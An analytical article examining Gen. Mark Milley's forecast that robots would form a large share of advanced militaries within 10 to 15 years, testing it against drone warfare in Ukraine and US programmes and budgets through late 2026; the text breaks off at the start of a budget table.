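# Gen. Mark Milley's 2023 forecast of robotic militaries within 10 to 15 years

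## What Milley predicted, and how it could be checked

General Mark Milley was chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post, from 1 October 2019 until he retired at the end of September 2023, according to Georgetown University's *Mark Milley*, a profile of him as a fellow there. Before that he was the Army's chief of staff. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president, the secretary of defense and the National Security Council, but "commands no troops in battle", as CBS News' *Gen. Mark Milley looks back at war in Afghanistan* put it. Milley could therefore press for a different kind of force but could not order one.

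In 2023, his last year in the post, Milley told several audiences that robots would make up a large part of advanced countries' armed forces within ten to fifteen years, or between 2033 and 2038. He worded the forecast differently almost every time, and the differences matter for judging whether he was right.

### The statements, 2020 to 2024

Milley was still tentative about the idea in December 2020. At an online event held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he called it "theoretically conceivable" that whole tank units might one day have no crews, air squadrons no pilots and ships no sailors, but added, "I'm not saying it's going to happen" (transcript, *A Conversation with Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Brookings, 2020). He expected advanced societies to make serious combined use of robotics, AI and other new technologies from the mid to late 2030s or early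 2040s, perhaps mid-century at the latest.

In a podcast interview released by the Eurasia Group Foundation (2023) on 21 March 2023, Milley no longer used the conditional. He said that within fifteen years, if not sooner, "significant portions of armies and navies and air forces" would be robotic. The quotation comes from Business Insider's *Top US general predicts that much of the world's armies* (2023), whose headline replaced "significant portions" with "much of".

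Ten days later he spoke to Kevin Baron of Defense One, a US defence news site. He said that over the next ten to fifteen years you would see "large portions of advanced countries' militaries become robotic". He gave the United States "five to seven years to make some fundamental modifications to our military", which puts the deadline between 2028 and 2030. Defense One (2023) released the recording as episode 122 of its radio series, but its own article, *‘Lower the Rhetoric’ on China, Says Milley* (2023), covered China and Taiwan and didn't mention robots. The robotics remarks appear in an Epoch Times story that Salisbury CND, a British disarmament group, reposted as *‘It Is Skynet’* (2023). The story's reporter wrote that Milley expected the most powerful armies to be "predominantly robotic" within a decade. That word, like the "largely" of other retellings, is a paraphrase that goes further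 than Milley's "large portions", which could mean well short of half.

Milley also gave an interview to the journal Foreign Affairs that spring, in which he came closest to quantifying his forecast. In Foreign Affairs' *American Aid Alone Won’t Save Ukraine*, he said that "a very large percentage" of future trucks, tanks and ground forces would be unmanned. He added that 70 percent of the navy, air force and army would still be there in ten years, and that "about a third of that force we will need to fundamentally transform".

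*Innovation and National Security* (Milley, 2023), which Milley adapted from a speech he gave on 9 May 2023, predicts "a pilot-less—or at least partially piloted—Air Force" within ten to fifteen years, along with a navy and a tank force wholly or partially without sailors and crews. Every prediction allows for partial automation, which makes this version almost impossible to get wrong, since an air force with a single drone squadron is already partially piloted.

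At the National Press Club in Washington on 30 June 2023, Milley predicted that part of the world's advanced militaries would likely be robotic in the next ten to fifteen years. The Pentagon's report, Garamone's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era*, quotes him as saying "at least third of the advanced industrial militaries of the world". The National Guard association's report, NGAUS's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence* (2023), gives the phrase as "at least a third". Read literally, this could mean that one military in three will become robotic, but the more natural reading is that a third of each will.

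In October 2023, Milley told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he expected AI to serve the command and control of military operations within ten to fifteen years at most, according to Fox News' *US military needs AI vehicles, weapon systems to be superior global force*. This remark is often quoted alongside these forecasts, but it is a different prediction, because it could come true at a headquarters that has no robots.

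In June 2024, after he had retired, Milley said that sophisticated militaries such as the American, Russian and Chinese would "become robotic" over ten to fifteen years, though "it won't be 100 percent", MeriTalk reported. A month later, at an event held by the news outlet Axios, he estimated the robotic share of the US military alone. *One third of US military could be robotic by 2039* (Ceder, 2024) quotes him: "my guess is a third, maybe 25% to a third". Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* adds that he thought the number of human troops "will probably be reduced" and that other nations' forces would be "similarly designed".

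In June 2023 Milley predicted that at least a third of a military would be robotic, but a year later a third was the top of a range that he himself called a guess. He also narrowed the forecast from armed forces in general to those of advanced countries, and then to the American military. He counts the ten to fifteen years from whenever he is speaking, so the July 2024 version runs to between 2034 and 2039. The Epoch Times story says he has claimed since 2016 that the US would field substantial robotic ground forces by 2030, which was also about fourteen years away when he first said it. A forecast that stays about the same number of years away deserves some suspicion, although the 2020 Brookings dates were later than the 2023 ones, so the dates have not always moved back.

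The "third" may come from the Foreign Affairs interview, where it is the part of the force that needs transforming. If so, the figure first referred to modernisation and only later to robots. The 70 percent figure also roughly limits how much of the force uncrewed systems can replace. If that share of a mostly crewed force is still in service in 2033, they cannot replace much more than the other 30 percent by then. They could also be added to the existing force, which is more likely with small, cheap drones.

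### The argument and its critics

Milley starts from a distinction between war's nature and its character, which he takes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. War's nature stays the same: it is a violent contest of political wills, full of fear and chance. Its character is how, where and with what weapons people fight. That shifts with every new weapon but changes fundamentally only occasionally, and Milley holds that the present change is the largest in recorded history.

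Milley argues that sensors are driving the change. Satellites watch the ground, and phones, GPS watches and fitness trackers give away their owners' locations. Precision munitions can then strike what the sensors find from long range, and hypersonic missiles fly too fast for current defences. As he put it in the May speech, "What you can see, you can shoot." He says that to survive, a force has to be small, dispersed, nearly invisible and always on the move. In his account, robotics changes how forces move because machines can go places without their crews, and AI speeds up decisions. To illustrate the value of speed, he likes to cite Napoleon, who he says wrote his orders at two in the morning and had his marshals attacking before the British had finished their tea. He concludes that the first country to combine these technologies will have a decisive advantage at the start of the next war.

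The early steps of the argument are stronger than the later ones. Units that must be small and mobile can still be crewed by people. In *Strategic Inflection Point*, an article for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Milley (2023) draws a different lesson from the same premises, that the forces will need resilient leaders who can act on little guidance. Getting from dispersal to robots requires a further premise, that uncrewed machines are cheap enough to lose. The article mentions inexpensive drones but doesn't develop this point. None of the steps explains why the forecast is a third rather than a tenth or a half.

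Milley bases his claim about early advantage mostly on Germany. He argues that every major power had tanks, aircraft and radio between the world wars, but that only the Wehrmacht at first combined them into a way of fighting, and that it overran Europe in 18 months. Historians have disputed this account for decades. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser argued that Germany had no ready-made blitzkrieg doctrine in 1940 and owed its victory over France largely to a gamble, improvisation by field commanders and Allied mistakes. Only about one German division in ten was armoured or motorised; most of the army walked, and horses pulled its supplies. This weakens the claim that Germany planned a new kind of war, but it also supports Milley's broader point, because it shows that a small modern part of an army can decide a campaign. In that case, the size of the modern part, which is what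 he put a number on, matters less than he implied.

Milley concedes that Germany eventually lost to the industrial might of the United States, together with the Soviet Union and the other Allies. He worries that next time there may not be 18 months to recover. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical study in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when a war is existential and the two sides are technologically matched, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. It adds that new weapons have repeatedly fed peacetime illusions of control. If that is right, an early lead in robots would give a country only an initial advantage, and a country that had cut its troops to pay for robots would be short of the people it needed.

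The journalist Spencer Ackerman was harsher in Forever Wars' *Mark Milley's Last Mistake*, calling *Strategic Inflection Point* "gibberish" and its account of technological change "briefing-slide deep". He complained that Milley lists loitering munitions, robotics, sensors, AI-driven weapons and long-range fires but never ranks them or explains what using them should achieve. Milley's proposed remedy is closer cooperation between the services, which the US military has been moving towards for at least 40 years. Ackerman also found nothing in the article about climate change. Some of this is score-settling over Milley's conduct under President Trump, but the complaint about priorities is valid. Without a ranking, readers can't tell how much of a future budget Milley thought should go to robots, so they can't derive his one-third figure.

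### The 2024 essay with Eric Schmidt

Milley and Schmidt (2024) supplied the missing premise about cost a year later in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. They put the price of a simple first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers through a video feed, at about $500, and wrote that ten could immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. Even the MQ-9 Reaper, one of the most expensive drones, cost about a quarter as much as an F-35 fighter. They expected ground robots to lead the first phase of future wars and "increasingly autonomous weapons systems" to dominate those wars. They also admitted that no country had yet begun to make the hardware for robot weapons at scale. Promoting the essay on NPR that August, Milley said the change was "not here in full yet" (transcript, Arizona Public Radio, 2024).

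In *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future*, the columnist Bay (2024) welcomed the attention their essay would get but objected that its main theme, that cheap drones and microchips are changing warfare, was not new.

After urging the Pentagon to back dozens of small drone start-ups, the essay discloses in a parenthesis that Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, "has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies", but it does not mention that he was building a drone start-up himself. Gizmodo, citing Forbes, had already described his attack-drone venture, White Stork, and UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones* dated its formal founding to August 2023, a year before the essay. In July 2025 Schmidt signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of the drone maker Swift Beat, a name White Stork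 had used earlier. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) refers to hundreds of thousands of drones that year.

Milley's commercial tie was looser. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Hires Retired General Mark Milley as Senior Adviser* (2024) reported his appointment in February 2024, and Semafor's *Military generals report for duty on Wall Street* (2024) described the work as advising the bank and its clients on geopolitical risk. This job has no bearing on his 2023 forecasts, which he made in uniform. Those had a different slant, because he was arguing for a faster overhaul of the force and a deadline helps that argument.

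### What "robotic" means

Milley did not define "robotic" in these remarks. His examples, a tank without a crew and a navy without sailors, suggest he meant *uncrewed* systems, which are aircraft, vehicles, vessels or munition carriers with no person aboard, whether steered by a distant operator or by software. A person steers a *remotely operated* system from a distance and makes each important decision. An *autonomous* system can carry out some or all of a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a person directing each step. *AI-enabled* describes software that has learned from data to recognise targets, make plans or sort intelligence, and it can also be used in a crewed aircraft or a command post. A $500 drone controlled by a distant pilot is uncrewed and remotely operated. If software guides it over the last stretch to its target, it is also partly autonomous.

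So a military could fulfil Milley's forecast with machines that people control at every moment, and in 2023 that was roughly what he said he wanted. In a June 2023 NPR interview, Michigan Public's *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war*, he described US policy as ensuring "that humans remain in the decision-making loop", a firmer commitment than the one in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He doubted that adversaries had the same policy and raised the possibility of international limits similar to past arms control.

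A human in the loop must approve each use of force. The retired general David Petraeus expected weaker human control, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2023) that people would be "on the loop", clearing a machine to act within a program they had set and then letting it operate on its own. By July 2024 Milley himself sounded less settled. He said that technology has no morality and "I lean toward humans in the loop", but he thought people would have to grapple with the question over the next decade. In his essay with Schmidt, Milley asks that military AI stay "under human command", which could describe either arrangement.

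### Four yardsticks

It is also unclear what the third is a third of. It could mean a third of an armed force's platforms, personnel posts, equipment spending, or combat effects, such as the targets it hits. These four measures can give very different results for the same unit, as a hypothetical brigade shows.

| Yardstick | Whole brigade | Uncrewed part | Share | At least a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
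| Platforms | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | Yes |
| Personnel posts | 4,000 | 400 working with uncrewed systems | 10% | No |
| Equipment spending | $500 million | $40 million | 8% | No |
| Combat effects | 100 targets hit | 60 | 60% | Yes |

The brigade meets the threshold on two measures and misses it on two, and lowering the threshold to Milley's 25 percent does not change any of the results. The gap between the measures is mostly due to price. If all the money went on platforms, the uncrewed ones cost about $27,000 each and the crewed ones $920,000, but each counts as one platform.

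Platform counts are also easy to manipulate. Suppose 1,300 of the 1,500 uncrewed machines are one-way attack drones, which explode on their targets. If the army counts them as ammunition, the brigade has only 200 uncrewed platforms out of 700, or 29 percent, and falls short of one-third even though its equipment is the same. Combat effects are hard to attribute, because a drone may find a target that a howitzer then destroys. Spending figures are harder to dispute, but they will understate the effect that any force of cheap robots has on the enemy.

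Milley never tied the robotic share of a military to spending or hits. His examples best fit a count of large platforms, while his remark about fewer troops suggests a count of personnel posts. If only platforms were counted, almost any army could meet the forecast by fielding enough small quadcopters. A navy without sailors or a tank force without crews would also change the number of posts and the budget, which are much harder to shift.

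## The war in Ukraine

Milley made his forecasts in the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, before drones had become either side's main weapon. In mid-2023 artillery still caused most of the casualties, and drones mostly spotted targets for the guns. Ukraine was already losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to a May 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, but many were cheap commercial quadcopters. The Atlantic Council's *Game Changers or Little Change* (2023) described how heavy losses had pushed Russia to reorganise its troops into small assault detachments with less firepower. In July 2023, Joshi argued in *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield* that mass still mattered. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, found that by late 2023 Russian units were better at linking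 reconnaissance to fire but still couldn't break through prepared defences, even with more men and ammunition.

The war therefore gave Milley good evidence for the first part of his argument, that sensors and precise weapons make it hard to survive in the open, but little evidence that robots would replace soldiers. In 2024, in NPR's *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future*, he still called the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza "snippets, some movie trailers" of future war. Most of the evidence for his forecast has come since then.

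### How drones displaced artillery and armour

Both sides had years of practice with small military drones before 2022, and at first they used them as improvised substitutes for artillery and air power, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds a vehicle or a few soldiers at the front, and a pilot some kilometres away then flies a small first-person-view (FPV) drone with an explosive charge into them. A howitzer may need many shells to hit a moving truck, but an FPV pilot can chase it. Ukraine ran short of shells in the winter of 2023–24, while the US Congress held up aid, and FPV drones filled much of the gap.

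Because both armies fight this way, neither can move safely near the front. A Ukrainian military spokesman told reporters in September 2026 that the "kill zone" now reaches 20 kilometres and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Rushton (2026) adds in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that drones have taken over many of the tank's jobs on both sides.

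They also stopped supply trucks and ambulances, so Ukraine turned to ground robots. Almost every Ukrainian brigade has acquired a ground-robot company or battalion, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout and attack. They passed 25,000 missions a month in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

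### Jamming and the answers to it

Most small drones depend on a radio link, so the obvious defence is to jam it. RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Pilots changed frequencies, and jammer operators did the same. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine soon followed. Jamming can't break that link, but the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or snap.

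Software can also help drones overcome jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and if the link fails during the final approach, the software tracks the target and steers the drone into it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that heavy jamming makes more autonomy in weapons nearly inevitable. He expects people to keep deciding when to use force but not to watch every weapon until it lands, and he notes that nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it.

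### Output, losses and missions

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky met scepticism when he first promised, in December 2023, to produce a million drones a year. By June 2026 he expected Ukraine to make about ten million by the end of the year, according to *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Костенко, 2026).

| Date | Measure | Figure | Who counted |
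|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Drones delivered to Russian forces | about 140,000 | Vladimir Putin |
| 2024 | Drones delivered to Russian forces | more than 1.5 million | Vladimir Putin |
| 2024 | FPV drones Ukraine bought | more than 1.5 million | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| 2025 | FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy | about 4.5 million | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| 2026 | Drones Ukraine expected to make | about 10 million | Zelensky (Костенко) |
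| Early 2025 | Drones' share of Russian equipment losses | 60–70% | RUSI |
| September 2026 | Drones' share of Russian casualties | about 70% | Ukraine's General Staff (Rushton) |
| January 2026 | Ukrainian ground-robot missions | 7,511 | Ukraine's defence ministry (Farrell) |
| August 2026 | Ukrainian ground-robot missions | more than 25,000 | UNITED24 Media |
| October 2026 | Ukrainian ground-robot missions | 31,398 | Ukraine's defence ministry (Farrell) |

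The rows are not directly comparable, because they mix purchases, deliveries and promises. Twelve days before Zelensky forecast ten million, a senior defence ministry official called four million a year far too few, according to Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*. By July Zelensky described ten million as current output and 20 million as the target (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The growth itself is clear. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of almost 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the title, and it measures deliveries to one buyer rather than production.

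The casualty figures have a firmer basis than most wartime claims, though Ukraine verifies them itself. Crews record each hit on video in a battlefield data system called Delta, and a government agency checks it. From these records, the ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones between January and late October 2026. In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 total Russian losses. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to film everything and to claim doubtful cases. If Ukraine was building ten million drones a year, it made about 27 for every Russian killed or severely wounded by a drone, although many of those drones scout, carry supplies or hit equipment.

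Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov puts the share much higher, at more than 95 percent, in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). His figure is for strikes, not casualties, and one artillery salvo can wound several people.

Ground-robot crews earn points too, so some of the fourfold rise since January may come from better record-keeping. The system logs only successful missions, which leaves the failure rate unknown. Ukraine's counts of Russian robots are even less reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that figure alongside a General Staff tally of 3,213 for the entire war.

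### An attack without infantry

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two carried automatic grenade launchers and 18 carried a pair of AT-4 anti-tank launchers each. The other eight were rolling bombs. These details come from Russian sources, which say that no soldiers went with the robots and that Russian drones stopped the attack (Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

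People still did most of the work. Defense Express describes the weapon carriers as remotely operated, so drivers and gunners would have controlled them by video from behind the front line. Soldiers had to arm the robots and bring them forward. Each AT-4 fires only once, so the 18 carriers had 36 shots between them before somebody had to reload the carriers. Even if the robots had reached the trenches, the corps would probably have needed infantry to search and occupy them.

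Machines have replaced people to a greater extent in defence. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line Ukrainian units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength in early 2026, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held five to ten kilometres of front. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000 people. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and drone-directed artillery covered the gaps. Milley predicted this kind of substitution, but Ukraine adopted it because it was short of infantry, and its commanders still want more infantry.

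### Two drone branches

Ukraine had no formal drone-operator trade before the war, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. In 2024 it set up its Unmanned Systems Forces, which the Centre describes as the first separate military branch of its kind in the world. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* gives June 2026 figures showing that the branch has 2.5 percent of the armed forces' personnel and makes 35 percent of the hits on enemy targets. That is about 22,000 people in a force of about 900,000. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the branch struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026.

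Russia's defence minister announced a similar branch in December 2024, and it was formed in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the retired Polish colonel Ireneusz Kulesza, lists eight brigades with a known chain of command and four whose chain of command is unknown. Below them are regiments attached to armies, and drone battalions inside artillery and engineering brigades. Ukrainian estimates from early 2026 put the branch at about 80,000 people, or roughly 5 percent of Russia's 1.5 million authorised troops, with plans to double it within the year. Russia may simply include a wider range of units in its branch than Ukraine does.

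### Ukraine on the four yardsticks

Ukraine passes one-third easily on combat effects, whether the right figure is 70 percent or 95.

Ukraine's military also meets the forecast when measured by platforms, if every drone counts as one. If disposable drones count as ammunition, the result depends on the number of reusable aircraft and ground robots. According to Axe, Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. They would outnumber its tanks, but the army also has many crewed trucks and pickups.

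Ukraine's military falls far short of Milley's one-third share when measured by personnel. Its drone branch accounts for 2.5 percent of the force. The full share working with drones is higher because most drone crews serve in ordinary brigades, but reaching a third would take about 300,000 people.

The drones' share of spending is the hardest to judge. Ten million small drones at $500 each would cost $5 billion. Ukraine also builds about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to build 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At about $55,000 each, the reported price of one common model, a year's output at the current rate would cost $6 billion. The combined $11 billion is about a sixth of Ukraine's total military spending in 2024. The drones' share of equipment spending alone would be higher, but counting the heavy weapons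 that allies donate would lower it. The true share could be above or below a third.

### How much of this is autonomous

Remotely operated machines do almost all of this work, and the latest advances in autonomy are in driving rather than shooting. In November 2026 a National Guard unit showed a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the drive. Days later the manufacturer Tencore publicised a 17-hour front-line run under AI control as a world first, though in an interview published on 11 November it had called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). If driving a route that soldiers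 have already mapped is still news, autonomous combat on unfamiliar ground is some way off.

### Revolution or evolution

Horowitz says the war proves that the character of warfare has changed. He calls the new era one of "precise mass", in which cheap manufacturing, widely available guidance and some autonomy let almost any country, and some militias, strike accurately in large numbers. He notes that in the Red Sea the US Navy used $2 million missiles to shoot down drones costing $20,000 to $50,000, fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. He dislikes the word "revolutionary" because in the 1990s the argument over its definition distracted from the substance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), however, argues that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars work.

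Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued the opposite in *Back in the Trenches*, a Foreign Affairs essay of August 2023. He noted that armies in the world wars lost tanks at rates as high as those in Ukraine and kept using them. The same weapons were in use when Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in 2022 and when other offensives failed. Biddle attributed the difference to how deep and well prepared the defences were and how skilfully each side fought. Kofman, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, likewise finds that new systems worked alongside old ones and did not make them obsolete. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive because countermeasures are developing so fast.

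A commentary in War on the Rocks borrows a comparison from Jeremy Black, who called the age of cavalry "the age of bad infantry". Mounted knights dominated because the institutions that had produced disciplined foot soldiers had collapsed. Drones may dominate in Ukraine because of a similar weakness, and the half-empty brigades fit that explanation. But Russia also relies on drones, and it had nearly twice as many troops in the field, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Syrsky Says Russia's 2026 Offensive Failed Despite Nearly 2-to-1 Troop Advantage*. A shortage of troops therefore can't fully explain why drones dominate.

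The two camps are partly answering different questions. Biddle asks what decides battles, while Horowitz asks who can afford to strike and at what price. The Hoover Institution is closer to Horowitz, arguing that even cheap systems can reshape a battlefield once an army uses them at scale and can replace them quickly. Events since 2023 have weakened Biddle's point about tanks, which now rarely appear in assaults, but his point about prepared defences has held up better.

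Horowitz also undercuts Milley's claim that moving early brings a decisive advantage. He thinks first movers gain most from weapons that are expensive and purely military, such as stealth aircraft. Drones are cheaper and have civilian uses, and Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's within months.

### Air and sea

Small drones dominate the land war partly because neither side controls the air over the front. An air force that could bomb drone crews, workshops and supply roads at will would make them less dominant. Crewed aircraft remain important, and Russian jets release heavy glide bombs from beyond the reach of most defences.

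The case for robots is in one way stronger at sea, where Ukraine, with almost no navy, used explosive drone boats and missiles to sink several Russian warships and drive most of the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol. But the Black Sea is small, and Ukraine launched from its own coast. Drone boats would have to cross far greater distances in the Pacific, and they don't replace submarines or the ships that carry troops and supplies. Horowitz nevertheless extended his argument to fleets in a May 2026 War on the Rocks article, *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*.

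### The fighting in late 2026

The war was still going on in December 2026. Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres that year and Ukraine had retaken more than 1,200, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine’s Top General Says*. In 2025 Ukraine had lost about 3,400 square kilometres. Drapatyi also claimed 15 Russian casualties for every Ukrainian one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated a much lower ratio of about two to one for the war up to the end of 2025. The hardest fighting was around Sloviansk and Kramatorsk, Kostiantynivka, Dobropillia and Huliaipole.

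Both sides were also expanding the long-range war. Ukraine was setting up a permanent command, separate from its drone branch, to plan strikes deep inside Russia (Militarnyi, *Ukraine's Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia*, 2026). Russia was attacking Ukraine with faster, jet-powered drones. Drapatyi said Ukrainian defences shot down 80 percent of them, but he called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026).

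## The United States

In 2000, 23 years before Milley's forecast, Congress set goals for unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001. A third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, pushed for both goals, arguing that the country would no longer accept the casualties of earlier wars.

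The act's second goal covered the whole fleet of ground combat vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* narrowed it to a third of the vehicles in Future Combat Systems, an Army programme to build a new family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. This made the goal easier to meet, because thousands of existing tanks and troop carriers no longer counted. It also tied the goal to a single programme, whose crewed vehicles Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled in 2009. The Army dropped its main ground robot, the MULE, within about two years.

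The military missed both goals completely. In 2010 the Air Force had about 160 long-range bombers, all with crews. The Pentagon had abandoned a joint Air Force and Navy combat drone in 2006. The Navy later landed that drone's successor, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier, but then decided to buy a refuelling drone instead. In 2015 the Army had thousands of small robots for bomb disposal but no uncrewed fighting vehicle in service.

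*The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016), a study carried out with students at Bard College, traced 30 systems that Peter Singer had described in his 2009 book *Wired for War* and found 14 of them cancelled or inactive. The Marines gave up on a four-legged pack robot because it was too loud, after the programme had cost a reported $42 million. The Navy cut its order for Fire Scout helicopters from 177 to 61 when changing requirements drove up the cost. The survivors included the Predator and Reaper aircraft, the hand-launched Raven and the PackBot bomb-disposal robot, all of which did jobs that US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed done every day. Enemies in both wars could rarely shoot an aircraft down, so neither war required a stealthy robot bomber.

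The military could easily have claimed success using a different count. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2012 that drones had grown from 5 percent of American military aircraft in 2005 to almost a third, but most of these drones were Ravens, which weigh about two kilograms.

### Programmes since 2023

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023, while Milley was still chairman. She promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, deliveries were in the hundreds, according to press reports. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in bulk, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control drones from many manufacturers together. It handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which MeriTalk's *Hegseth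 Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes as essentially Replicator's successor.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to smaller and cheaper drones. In July 2025 he ordered the services to equip every squad with them by the end of fiscal 2026, and that December the Pentagon set out a $1 billion purchasing plan called Drone Dominance. In its first phase, 12 companies were to deliver 30,000 drones by July 2026 at about $5,000 each. Ukraine makes almost that many in a day, at the rate Zelensky gives. By the last phase the Pentagon hoped to order 150,000 at $2,300 each.

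*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported at the end of September that defence officials were facing "severe technical and structural bottlenecks" as they tried to buy and deploy affordable drones. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the military for buying new technology too slowly and for only partly adapting its training and doctrine to the lessons of recent wars.

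The Air Force's main project is the collaborative combat aircraft, a jet drone that flies alongside crewed fighters and takes orders from their pilots. In 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall used a planning figure of 1,000 drones. The service has about 2,000 crewed fighters, so 1,000 drones would be a third of the combined force. Two competing prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force plans to buy only 100 to 150 drones in the first batch and to have the first in service before 2030.

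The Navy's plans also come close to Milley's range. In 2024 its long-term goal was 381 crewed ships and 134 large uncrewed surface and underwater vessels, which would make 26 percent of the fleet uncrewed. Milley may have had such plans in mind when he guessed at "25% to a third", though he never said so. But the Navy's goal was decades away, and so far it has a handful of large prototypes. Its Orca robot submarine ran years late and far over budget. In June 2026 a House committee drafted provisions that would require the Navy's leaders to develop a clear strategy for drone boats (Williams, 2026, *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*).

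The Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025, after years of trials, because a machine costing about $3 million was too easy a target for drones costing under $1,000. Milley and Schmidt made the same cost argument about Russian tanks, and it applies whether or not a vehicle has a crew. The Army has ordered 624 small wheeled robots to carry infantry equipment, but Ukrainian crews use ground robots for supply on a far larger scale.

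The U.S. military's use of AI has advanced faster in headquarters than in vehicles. The Carnegie Endowment found in August 2026 that AI was playing a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but that wider adoption could be harder, especially in physical autonomous systems.

### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress has granted

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). The Group would spend only part of this itself. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the services would run many of the programmes and called the Group a "pathfinder" that tests systems with their makers. The request comes to almost $74 billion when all drone and counter-drone lines are included,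 according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

Nearly all the Group's new money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon planned to get most of the rest of its budget through the annual appropriations bill. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a much smaller sum in that bill. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Group and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones.

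| Fiscal year | Purpose | Amount | Status | Source |
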